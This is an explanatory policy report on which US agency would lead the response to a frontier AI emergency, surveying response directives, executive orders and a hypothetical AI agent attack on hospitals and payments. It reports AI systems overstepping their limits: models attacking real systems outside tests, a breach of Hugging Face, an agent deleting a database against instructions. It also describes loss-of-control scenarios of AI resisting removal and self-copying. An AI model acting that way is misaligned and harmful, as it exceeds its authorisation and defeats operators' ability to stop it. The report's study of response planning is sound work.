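# Who would lead the US government's response to a frontier AI emergency

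## What is a frontier AI emergency, and what does a lead agency do?

A frontier AI emergency is an incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day (a frontier model) in which the government's response cannot wait for normal procedure. It can involve theft, in which somebody steals the model; large-scale harm, in which somebody uses the model to hurt a great many people or the model does so by malfunctioning; or loss of control, in which the model acts outside what its operator authorised and the operator cannot promptly stop it. Several US government agencies could respond to each of these, but it is much less clear which would take charge.

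If a developer called Washington at two in the morning to report that something had gone badly wrong with its newest model, a duty officer would first have to decide whom to wake. Those officials would then have to decide quickly, with few facts, which agency should lead the response.

### Theft, large-scale harm and loss of control

A thief would want the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the files that store them and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. For example, an employee could copy a new model's weights to a server abroad. The developer may not notice for some time, because it still has its own copy.

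*AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of workshop slides from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, the federal standards body), gives an example of large-scale harm in which a criminal uses a model's help to make a bioweapon. Where to set the threshold for such harm is a choice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) sets the threshold for an AI catastrophe at deaths, injuries or property losses on the scale of a major natural disaster. An emergency can begin well before harm reaches that scale, since officials would want to act while the pathogen was still in the laboratory.

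Loss of control already has some small real-world precedents. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that AI systems told only to complete a cybersecurity test have attacked real computers outside the test. In one such case, in July 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Raunak and Cihon instead sort incidents by whether the AI is the target of an attack or the source of the harm. The first category includes theft and other breaches of a model's security. The second includes everything from bioweapons to chatbots that flatter a user's delusions. That range is sensible for general guidance but far too wide for deciding which incidents justify a call at night.

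The options that remain matter more to a responder. Nobody can recall stolen weights, because the thief can copy the files, store them offline and pass them on. Once a copy is out, responders have to find out who has it, deny them the chips to run it, and warn the people they are likely to attack. A developer that catches the transfer halfway can still cut the connection, which is a strong reason to keep an emergency phone line staffed. When a criminal misuses a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can close the account or withdraw the model. That prevents the next attack but does nothing about a pathogen already in circulation.

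It may be possible to stop an AI system that is out of control, because it has to run on physical hardware. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centres, networks, power, factories and robots as things such a system would need to operate at global scale. Responders can contain the system by cutting off its access to these, but the disruption increases steeply from isolating one server to shutting down a power grid. If the system has already copied its own weights to outside machines, responders face the equivalent of a theft, but with no person to arrest for it.

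The caller may not know which kind of emergency it is, either. Unusual traffic leaving a data centre could be the work of a foreign intelligence service, a dishonest employee or the model itself. The duty officer would turn to a different agency in each case.

### How much loss of control counts

How often a lead agency would be called on depends on how loss of control is defined. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which, read literally, includes a model that cheats on a test. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, whose wording Gruetzemacher adopts, uses a much narrower definition, limited to scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible".

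Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, tried to bring some order to this. The team, from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official or consensus definitions, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to put a price on. They ended up with three degrees:

- Deviation, which does some harm and is easy to contain. A coding agent deleted a company's database against instructions; OpenAI's Operator agent bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option.
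- Bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain. In one scenario an AI locks administrators out of critical systems and resists removal while hospitals and ports slow down. Eight of the 12 scenarios belong here.
- Strict loss of control, which is total and permanent. The other four scenarios all end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues set the line between Deviation and Bounded loss of control at $1.4 billion of economic damage. A 2011 Department of Homeland Security risk assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in damage, and they adjusted that figure for inflation. They do not count anything below the line as loss of control, and in late 2025 they judged that no AI incident had yet crossed it.

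This is useful for seeing what researchers worry about, but less useful during an emergency, when nobody yet knows the total cost. Stix and colleagues meant to measure severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) separately from persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), but they used the same dollar estimate for both, so persistence adds no information to their chart. The least expensive of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion, roughly 20 times the threshold, so there is no concrete example in the range between, where a first real emergency might well fall.

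The definition at the top of this section depends on facts the developer can give over the phone, namely whether the system did something nobody authorised and whether the developer can stop it now. It will produce some false alarms, and Stix and colleagues worry about people "crying wolf". False alarms seem tolerable if they only wake an official. But the definition would be a poor basis for ordering a data centre to shut down, so the threshold for reporting an incident should probably be lower than the threshold for using emergency powers.

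### What leading involves

A lead agency is the agency the government has named in advance to direct or coordinate the federal response to a type of incident. Presidential Policy Directive 44 (PPD-44), which President Obama signed in 2016, describes the job for large domestic incidents. Robert Roller, a planning chief at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), summarizes the directive in the journal Domestic Preparedness, writing in a personal capacity. By his account, the lead agency appoints a senior official to run the response, works out which other agencies need to be involved, sets objectives, looks for gaps, coordinates with states and companies, keeps information flowing and serves as the main public spokesperson.

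These duties start only once an agency has the lead. Before that, somebody must receive the developer's report and declare an incident, which moves the other agencies off their normal schedule. Somebody must also decide when the incident is over, which may be the hardest decision with AI. Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a system from neutralising it, and warns that lifting containment too early puts responders back where they started, because a hostile system could leave dormant copies on other machines.

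A lead agency has limited authority over the other agencies in a response. Most agencies have their own emergency powers, and as Roller explains, the limits on those powers generally prevent one cabinet secretary from directing another's work. The main exception is a disaster or emergency that the president has declared under the Stafford Act, the law on federal disaster relief, when FEMA can assign tasks to other departments and pay for them. PPD-44 created no new authority. Supporting agencies therefore keep their own powers, such as investigating crimes or imposing sanctions, and use them within a plan that the lead agency coordinates.

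Roller's two historical cases show what happens when it is unclear who is in charge. During Hurricane Katrina in 2005, one federal official answered to the Secretary of Homeland Security and another to the president. Roller writes that the official review identified their conflict as a significant contributor to the deaths. In the first weeks of the 2009 flu pandemic, the health department had the lead, but the Secretary of Homeland Security spoke for the government because the Senate had not yet confirmed a health secretary. The review of that response also found coordination problems. Neither case proves that a single leader would have done better, since both had a leader on paper. The problem was that a second official could plausibly claim the same role.

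*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), which looks at the British government, recommends choosing a lead institution for each class of crisis in advance. It lists this among the first things to fix because it costs little and a government can do it before anything happens.

Response also differs from sharing information, reporting incidents, testing models before release and enforcing rules on developers. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides on the work of the industry's Frontier Model Forum, defines information sharing as the continuous exchange of knowledge about risks, incident reporting as formal notice to an authority after the event, and response as containing the incident and recovering from it in real time. The slides caution against assuming that a duty to report can replace the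 ability to respond. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a White House group in which AI developers and essential services exchange news of software vulnerabilities, which is information sharing. A testing body may know a model better than anyone else in government but have no staff to send to a data centre.

### The agencies that could be involved

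Nine bodies come up again and again:

- CAISI is the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI. Its new name is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) has its officials reporting informally to a White House office. It is tiny and has no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).
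- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and helps companies and civilian agencies defend their networks.
- The NSA, the National Security Agency, intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems.
- The FBI investigates crime, espionage and hacking inside the United States, and has a leading role in major cyber incidents under the 2016 directive PPD-41.
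- FEMA coordinates federal disaster relief. It also helps with incidents outside the Stafford Act, eleven times in 2022 and 2023 by the count in the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026), though President Trump has suggested dissolving it in its current form.
- The Treasury imposes financial sanctions and works with banks on the security of the financial system.
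- The Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control bureau, decides which advanced chips and other sensitive technologies may leave the country.
- The National Cyber Director advises the president on cybersecurity from an office in the White House.
- The National Security Council brings the president's senior security officials together, and its staff coordinate policy between departments.

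### Why the question is live

A frontier AI emergency no longer seems like a distant possibility. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to the AI Security Institute. The institute then built harder tests.

The hardest test, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs without human help. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage; the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.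 GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute said the results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models have reached its "Critical" level. OpenAI reserves that level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given a general goal.

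The test conditions favored the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that its cyber safeguards were off. A customer using the public version against a company with alert staff should expect to do much worse. But someone running stolen weights on their own machines would have no reason to use the developer's safeguards, so they would have something close to the model the institute tested.

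## Has any US agency been assigned to lead the response?

President Trump's main published directives on AI do not put any agency in charge of responding to a frontier AI emergency. They do assign many related tasks, such as testing models, defending government networks and prosecuting hackers. The closest thing to a lead is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that started work in October 2026 and has told AI companies to report incidents. Whether it would also run the response depends on its charter. A classified annex to a June 2026 memorandum could also assign the role.

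### The AI Action Plan

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025 as a list of recommended policy actions, most of them meant to speed up American AI. In a short passage on incident response, the plan assumes that AI systems in critical services may fail and recommends extending the government's existing response methods to cover AI.

Most of that work would go to NIST, which houses CAISI. NIST would work with AI and cybersecurity companies so that incident response teams' standards, frameworks and equipment cover AI. That equipment includes "fly-away kits", the gear a team carries to the site of an incident. CISA's playbooks, the step-by-step instructions that civilian agencies follow after a cyberattack, would also change to require an agency's chief information security officer to consult its chief AI officer and CAISI.

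The plan would also have the Department of Homeland Security set up a centre through which operators of critical infrastructure share warnings about AI threats, and have CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden, lists export controls, intellectual property protection and national security screening as measures against foreign adversaries.

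This is all preparation, information sharing, testing or prevention. From the Action Plan alone, a reader might reasonably expect CAISI to be consulted early in an incident, but only as an adviser. The playbooks cover incidents on civilian agencies' own systems, whereas a frontier model usually runs on computers owned by its developer or a cloud company. If a developer found its newest model copying itself to outside servers, the playbooks would contain no instructions for federal officials.

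### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic said its Mythos model was too dangerous to release publicly. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is almost entirely about cybersecurity.

Trump gave three bodies 30 days to strengthen the government's own defences. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency group, would protect classified and military systems, and the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) would protect his department's networks. CISA would issue binding directives to civilian agencies. It would also help states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including frontier models in some cases.

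The order directs the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators, who would join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities, checks the ones people find, and helps decide which patches go out first. This is the closest thing in the order to an emergency response. If criminals used a stolen model to find vulnerabilities in banking software, the clearinghouse could get them fixed faster, but it would not be responsible for finding the thieves or shutting down their copy of the model.

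The order's testing provisions are more detailed. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides which models cross it, after consulting the National Cyber Director, CISA and others. A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump added a clause stating that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing of AI models.

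This could help in an emergency, because officials would already know something about the model. But the designation creates no duty to respond, and developers can decline to take part. The benchmark measures only cyber skills, so a model unusually good at helping people make pathogens would not qualify on that ground. State officials and outside experts also cannot use the scheme in their planning. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that in August the White House had no plans to publish the framework and would share the details only with a select group of companies.

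The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and it cites statutes on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud. This approach suits cases where a person deliberately uses AI to commit a crime. It is much less clear whom a prosecutor would charge if a model broke into a company during a test without being told to, as happened at Hugging Face the following month.

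The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists a "lead agency" and a due date for each of the order's tasks. "Lead agency" here means the agency responsible for completing a task, such as prioritising the security of certain networks by 2 July. The label gives very little indication of who would take charge if a developer reported an emergency.

### The two national security memoranda

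Three days later Trump issued a companion document on AI in the military, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. That document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), defines "AI incident response" to cover preparing for, detecting, analysing, fixing and recovering from degraded performance, data loss or "spillage" in AI systems, whether or not somebody caused them deliberately.

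The term appears nowhere in the public text outside its definition, so that text doesn't give anyone the job. Drafters usually define a term because they use it somewhere, so this one may be left over from an earlier draft, or it may matter in the classified annex that Trump ordered to be produced within 90 days (by 3 September 2026). A secret assignment would be of some use to a duty officer with clearance to read it, but it would not help a developer, a governor or a hospital trying to work out whom to call.

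The definition also fits parts of a frontier AI emergency poorly. Stolen weights could plausibly count as data loss or spillage. But when a model helps a criminal design a weapon, no data is lost and the model's performance does not degrade. In a loss of control, the system may be performing extremely well at a task nobody authorised. The definition does mention technical malfunctions, and a lawyer could probably stretch that to cover a runaway agent, but it seems meant for broken or hacked government systems.

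NSPM-11 assigns some duties related to theft. Within 120 days, the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA director had to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. The partnerships could include sharing intelligence about attackers, staging practice attacks, helping vet employees and improving security at data centres. They also cover distillation attacks, in which a competitor trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's. These measures are all defensive. The partnerships would give the NSA contacts at each company, which would be very useful in a crisis, but the NSA director shares the task with three other officials, and agencies have to coordinate their dealings with industry only "when practicable".

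Other parts of the memorandum cover testing methods, baseline security practices, intelligence on foreign AI and a reserve of outside AI experts. Trump did not address the memorandum to the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI.

A different memorandum from the same month, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), does give the NSA director power to issue orders, but only to protect national security systems. These are roughly the systems that handle classified, intelligence and critical military work. When one of them faces a substantial threat, the director can issue an emergency directive requiring the agency responsible to take any lawful action to protect it. The director also recommends how to respond to security incidents that affect these systems across the government.

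Suppose an AI agent on an agency's classified network started changing files without permission. The NSA director could probably order that agency to disconnect it, even if a contractor ran the system for the agency. The director would not have this power over the same agent doing commercial work in a developer's own data centre. All the frontier developers are private companies, so an emergency would most likely start in one of their data centres.

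### The September order, the accord and the task force

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed another executive order, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which does much less than its title suggests. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", and Dickey's *AI by any other name?* (2026) explains that federal agencies must use "super intelligence" and "SI" in their communications, websites and reports. The new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and old contracts and regulations can stay as they are.

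The deadline in Dickey's summary applied to the president's science and technology adviser, who had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition of super intelligence and any further executive action that seemed appropriate, which could include assigning roles. In early December the visible effect was still mostly a change in vocabulary, though Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still used the term "AI".

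On the same day, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and "police yourselves". Good internal controls could prevent an emergency or help a company notice one sooner, but they do not determine which part of the government would step in if the controls failed.

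The Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump announced on 4 October, is a better candidate. According to Trump, quoted in Chang's *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), its job is to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI, and to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. It will also reach out to AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026).

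Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads Trump's AI task force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reports that he leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator, while The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that four officials are in charge. Neither Clayton's office nor the Commission normally runs emergency operations. The News International also noted that Trump had not said what powers the task force would have.

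By 16 October the force had a charter and a 120-day deadline, which would expire around mid-February 2027 if the count started then. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". This is a real change from June, because a White House body now demands that developers tell it about a runaway model.

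Reporting is only the first step in a response. A task force led by the intelligence director and backed by the president could, and perhaps would, also take charge of the response informally. The claim that nobody leads is out of date if the charter gives Clayton that authority, but it still holds if he only coordinates policy and receives reports. The public announcement seems closer to describing the more limited role, since it concerns American leadership and outreach and does not mention emergencies.

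In November, the Justice Department created its own AI task force, which coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement. It also serves as the department's main link to the Super Intelligence Force, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*. This link makes it easier for prosecutors to find the right person at the White House, and it suggests that departments have begun to treat Clayton's group as the hub. But enforcement mostly deals with people who have already broken the law, and a response has to start before anyone knows whether a law has been broken.

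### The dispute over roles

While Trump was signing these documents, officials were arguing about who should do the work. Most of what is publicly known about the dispute concerns CAISI. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give it early access to their models. It already had similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A few days later it deleted the announcement. According to Gold's CNN report *'It feels like early COVID'*, the White House had asked for the deletion, saying the announcement would conflict with the executive order Trump was about to sign. The White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of interagency meetings.

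Some officials wanted to route model testing through the NSA, which already works with CAISI. Others told CNN that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would hinder testing. There was also talk of moving CAISI to another department or into the White House. OpenAI and others in the industry argued for keeping evaluations in a civilian agency, according to *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in government. The June order largely favored the NSA. The NSA's director decides which models count as covered, while NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is only consulted.

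The dispute over testing also matters for an emergency, because people who have spent weeks testing a model are among the few outside the company who might recognise strange behaviour or know which safeguards fail first. If CAISI is not in the interagency meetings, other agencies may not think to call it, and its staff may not know what those agencies are planning.

In June, Trump made CISA one of the three agencies responsible for the frontier model benchmark, and it has working relationships across all 16 sectors of critical infrastructure. But CISA was "nowhere to be seen" when he announced the Super Intelligence Force in October (Geller, 2026, *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*), even though the force's job includes coordinating with infrastructure operators. The force may well call CISA in when it needs to, but it would be better to know that before an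 emergency such as a hospital network going down.

The National Security Council is the obvious body to settle such disputes. But Horizon's guide says, based on press reports, that the council's cyber staff were not central to drafting the June order. The Office of the National Cyber Director, with a few dozen staff, reportedly did much of the drafting.

Administration officials told CNN that spreading the work over several agencies is right for a technology that touches so many industries. Some in Washington also defend the loose arrangement as flexible, because a fixed regime could soon be out of date. They have a point. If Trump had chosen a permanent lead in 2025, he might well have chosen badly. Horizon points out that the Treasury had very little to do with AI policy six months before it became one of the main players, and that a leap in what AI can do in biology would bring in a different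 set of agencies.

It is a weaker reason for leaving the emergency role open, though. Banks, hospitals and power companies do need different regulators, but they would keep those regulators if one agency led the emergency response. The president could also name a different lead for each kind of incident and revise the list every year. Written assignments have been a poor guide to which agency acts. Within weeks of the June directives, Commerce used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's models, though neither directive had given Commerce's export-control bureau a task.

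Older federal plans for disasters and cyberattacks remain in force, and some name their own leads. "EMPTY" in the table means only that the Action Plan and the public text of the June directives name nobody for that duty. The classified annex or the task force's charter may assign some of these duties.

| Duty | Responsible body | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Testing: evaluate frontier models for national security risks | CAISI | AI Action Plan |
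| Testing: decide which models are "covered frontier models" | NSA director | Federal Register, Executive Order 14409 |
| Defence: protect civilian federal systems | CISA | Federal Register, Executive Order 14409 |
| Defence: help developers protect their models | Secretaries of War and Energy, Director of National Intelligence, NSA director | The White House, NSPM-11 |
| Information sharing: find software flaws and distribute patches | Treasury | Federal Register, Executive Order 14409 |
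| Reporting: tell AI labs to report incidents | Super Intelligence Force | Stan |
| Enforcement: prosecute people who hack with AI | Attorney General | Federal Register, Executive Order 14409 |
| Response: prepare standards and equipment for response teams | NIST, including CAISI | AI Action Plan |
| Response: issue emergency directives for national security systems | NSA director | The White House, NSPM-12 |
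| Response: declare a frontier AI emergency | EMPTY | EMPTY |
| Response: lead after the theft of a model | EMPTY | EMPTY |
| Response: lead after large-scale harm from a model | EMPTY | EMPTY |
| Response: lead after loss of control on a company's own systems | EMPTY | EMPTY |
| Response: decide when the emergency is over | EMPTY | EMPTY |

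## Do the national disaster and cyber response plans fit an AI incident?

The national disaster and cyber response plans are old but still partly fit an AI incident. If an AI agent knocked out hospital networks, the plans would bring medical help to the hospitals and give the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies clear jobs within hours. They offer much less for handling the AI itself, because they don't assign anyone to order a model stopped, judge whether it is still active, or deal with its developer. The White House is also reviewing some of the plans, and FEMA has lost staff.

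### The disaster system

The National Response Framework is the federal guide to how government at all levels responds to disasters and emergencies. Under the framework, fire crews, hospitals and county emergency managers respond first, the governor sends state help when they run short, and the federal government adds more when the state runs short. In June 2026, Robert Fenton, then FEMA's acting head, called this approach "locally executed, state-led and federally supported", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service.

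Federal agencies deliver help through emergency support functions, which group agencies by the kind of help they provide. For example, the health department coordinates medical support, and FEMA coordinates information and planning. The framework's fourth edition, which is still current, added a function for working with businesses and infrastructure operators (FEMA, 2019). Separate annexes give instructions for particular hazards, such as long power cuts and biological, chemical and nuclear incidents, but none of the public annexes is about AI.

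Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 (HSPD-5), which President George W. Bush signed in 2003, makes the Secretary of Homeland Security the principal federal official for domestic incidents. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Secretary must coordinate the federal response to an emergency if any of four conditions is met: another federal agency asks for help, overwhelmed state and local authorities ask for help, more than one federal agency becomes substantially involved, or the president orders the Secretary to do so. An AI incident serious enough to occupy both the FBI and the Department of Health and Human Services would meet the third condition almost immediately.

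So the Secretary of Homeland Security has a default claim to coordinate. But when there is no Stafford Act declaration, the framework and PPD-44 also allow the president to designate a lead agency, or the agencies involved to agree on one. The Treasury might see a payments failure as its business while the FBI saw it as a crime. Both would have a reasonable case, and the Secretary would be coordinating two agencies that each expected to lead. If they could not agree, only the president could settle the dispute.

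### What the Stafford Act covers

Under the Stafford Act the president can declare either an emergency or a major disaster, and the difference matters for AI.

Under the legal definition, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces, an emergency is any occasion, whatever its cause, on which the president decides that states and localities need federal help to save lives, protect people and property, or reduce the danger of a catastrophe. A major disaster is a natural catastrophe, or a fire, flood or explosion from any cause, that the president judges severe enough to need major federal assistance. The definition of a major disaster also included "other catastrophes" until 1988, when Congress removed those words after years of argument over whether disaster law should cover man-made events such as the chemical contamination at Love Canal, New York.

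An AI-caused outage could therefore be an emergency if the president chose to call it one. That would be easy to justify if hospitals were turning ambulances away, and harder if only card payments had failed, at least until people could not buy food or medicine. The same outage would almost certainly not be a major disaster unless the AI also caused a fire or an explosion, for example by tampering with the controls at a chemical plant. President Trump did declare major disasters for COVID-19 in 2020, but it is much easier to describe a virus as a natural catastrophe than a computer program.

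An emergency declaration would generally make less money available to states than a major disaster declaration. The Stafford Act limits aid for a single emergency to $5 million unless the president finds that more is needed immediately, and it reserves most rebuilding grants for major disasters.

A president can also refuse a request for a declaration. George H. W. Bush turned down Alaska's request for an emergency declaration after the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989. President Carter refused Missouri a major disaster declaration during the deadly heat wave of 1980, though he still told FEMA's director to coordinate federal help. FEMA could likewise support the response to an AI incident without a declaration if the president directed it to or another agency asked. An agency that asks generally has to reimburse FEMA, which the Treasury could probably afford to do but CAISI could not.

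### The cyber system

PPD-41, which President Obama signed in 2016, divides the federal response to a cyber incident into three lines of effort that run at the same time. Dark Reading's *Obama Issues Federal Government Policy For Cyberattack Response* lists who leads each one:

- The FBI and its cyber task force lead threat response, which means working out who is behind the incident, collecting evidence and disrupting them.
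- The Department of Homeland Security leads asset response, which means helping victims to limit the damage and restore their systems. CISA now does this work.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support.

CISA compares asset response to firefighters and threat response to police who look for the arsonist. The comparison works less well for a runaway AI agent, because there may be no attacker to find, and stopping the agent may mean shutting down a program on servers that nobody attacked.

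PPD-41 does at least cover such an agent. It defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers computers, the information on them or the infrastructure they control, and does not require a human attacker. A "significant" incident is one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. Federal agencies grade incidents from 0 to 5, and those at level 3 or above count as "significant". A level 5 incident poses an imminent threat to wide-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or people's lives.

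The scale suits an AI that is already causing damage, but it is less useful for one that has copied itself to a hundred rented servers and so far done nothing else. Officials could still rate that as significant, because the test is about likely harm, but they would have to predict the model's behaviour from very little evidence.

For a significant incident, agencies can form a unified coordination group of the three lead agencies, the departments that oversee the affected industries and, where useful, companies and states. Members of the group keep their own powers. A second body, the Cyber Response Group, handles policy from the White House. The White House's *Annex for Presidential Policy Directive* names the president's cybersecurity coordinator "or an equivalent successor" as that group's chair. The White House abolished the coordinator's post in 2018, so officials would first have to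 determine who the successor is.

The National Cyber Incident Response Plan sets out how federal agencies, states and companies work together under the directive. It adds a fourth line of effort, the victim's own response. A developer whose model is stolen fits easily into the plan as a victim, but one whose model is attacking other people may not have suffered a breach, and would then have no obvious place in it.

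The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan* dates from 2016, and CISA published a draft update in December 2024. According to SecurityWeek, the draft separates detection, in which officials decide whether an incident is significant, from response, in which they contain it and recover. Under the draft, CISA would also develop separate plans for particular problems that need them, which could include AI. NIST is preparing related guidance. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed one workstream on attacks against AI systems and another on misuse and malfunction, and they were still asking whether the existing guidance was sufficient.

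### Which of these are still in force

In March 2025, Trump's order *Achieving Efficiency Through State and Local Preparedness* called for a review of most of the disaster documents. It gave the national security adviser until mid-November 2025 to recommend changes that would "move away from an all-hazards approach". The Congressional Research Service still treated the old documents as current in June 2026, and the government does not appear to have published a replacement since.

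| Document | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stafford Act | In force; both definitions date from 1988 |
| National Response Framework | 2019 edition in force; its support functions are under review |
| HSPD-5 | In force, under review |
| PPD-44 | In force, under review |
| PPD-41 | Apparently in force; not among the directives Trump listed for review |
| National Cyber Incident Response Plan | 2016 edition in force; the 2024 update is still a draft |

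The same order called for a national strategy within 90 days, but the White House took about 15 months to produce the *National Resilience Strategy* (2026). The strategy declares that the all-hazards approach "has reached the limit of its utility" and reserves federal effort for events that no state can manage alone or no company can coordinate. An AI agent loose in several states ought to qualify. But the strategy also asks officials to plan for realistic risks instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios", and many would probably put loss of control in the second group. Trump also ordered a National Risk Register of "natural and malign risks" to infrastructure, which may leave out an AI malfunction because it is neither natural nor, in the usual sense, malign.

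FEMA still coordinates disaster relief, but with fewer people. In *FEMA Workforce* (2026), the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, warned that staff cuts and a lack of planning may affect the agency's readiness. In May, a council appointed by Trump recommended that state and local governments lead disaster response with federal support, according to NSDA's *FEMA Review Council Releases Report* (2026). In *DHS Shutdown Effects* (2026), the Nevada Office of Emergency Management tells colleagues to expect FEMA's help "only for truly significant events" and higher thresholds for federal disaster declarations. Congress could change FEMA's structure by law, but a reform bill was still waiting for action in the full House in February, according to *Legislative Update* (2026) from NEMA, the association of state emergency managers.

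National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross left in November 2026, and the nominee to run CISA put his confirmation in serious doubt by refusing to say who won the 2020 election (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*). The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, filled in for a few days. Jay Clayton then became acting national cyber director (Geller, 2026, *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director*). He now runs the White House cyber office, the Super Intelligence Force and the intelligence office that PPD-41 puts in charge of intelligence support. This might make coordination much faster, but it depends on one person's temporary appointment, since the White House wants the Senate to confirm Davies to the cyber post.

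### An AI agent in the payment and hospital networks

Suppose card payments start to fail in three states one weekday morning, and hospitals there lose access to their patient records. The cause is an AI agent, but nobody knows that yet, or who started it.

In the first two hours, the response is local. Nurses switch to paper, some emergency rooms turn ambulances away, and county emergency managers redirect them. The payment company's security team looks for a fault in its own software. The disaster plans work as intended, and no federal official has to act.

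By the third hour, several hospitals have called the FBI and CISA. PPD-41 sets out both agencies' roles, so CISA helps the hospitals isolate infected machines while FBI agents collect evidence. The Treasury works with the banks, and the Department of Health and Human Services works with the hospitals.

Around hour five, CISA's analysts notice that the intruders in the hospitals and at the payment company behave alike. Each writes new attack code within minutes of losing access, in dozens of places at once. Somebody suggests that an AI agent is responsible. The Cyber Response Group meets and rates the incident at level 4 or 5, and the agencies form a unified coordination group. HSPD-5 also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to coordinate the federal response, because several agencies are now substantially involved.

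At hour eight the governors ask for an emergency declaration, and the president signs it. FEMA can now send medical teams and communications equipment, and assign tasks to other departments. The system is working about as well for the patients as it would after a hurricane.

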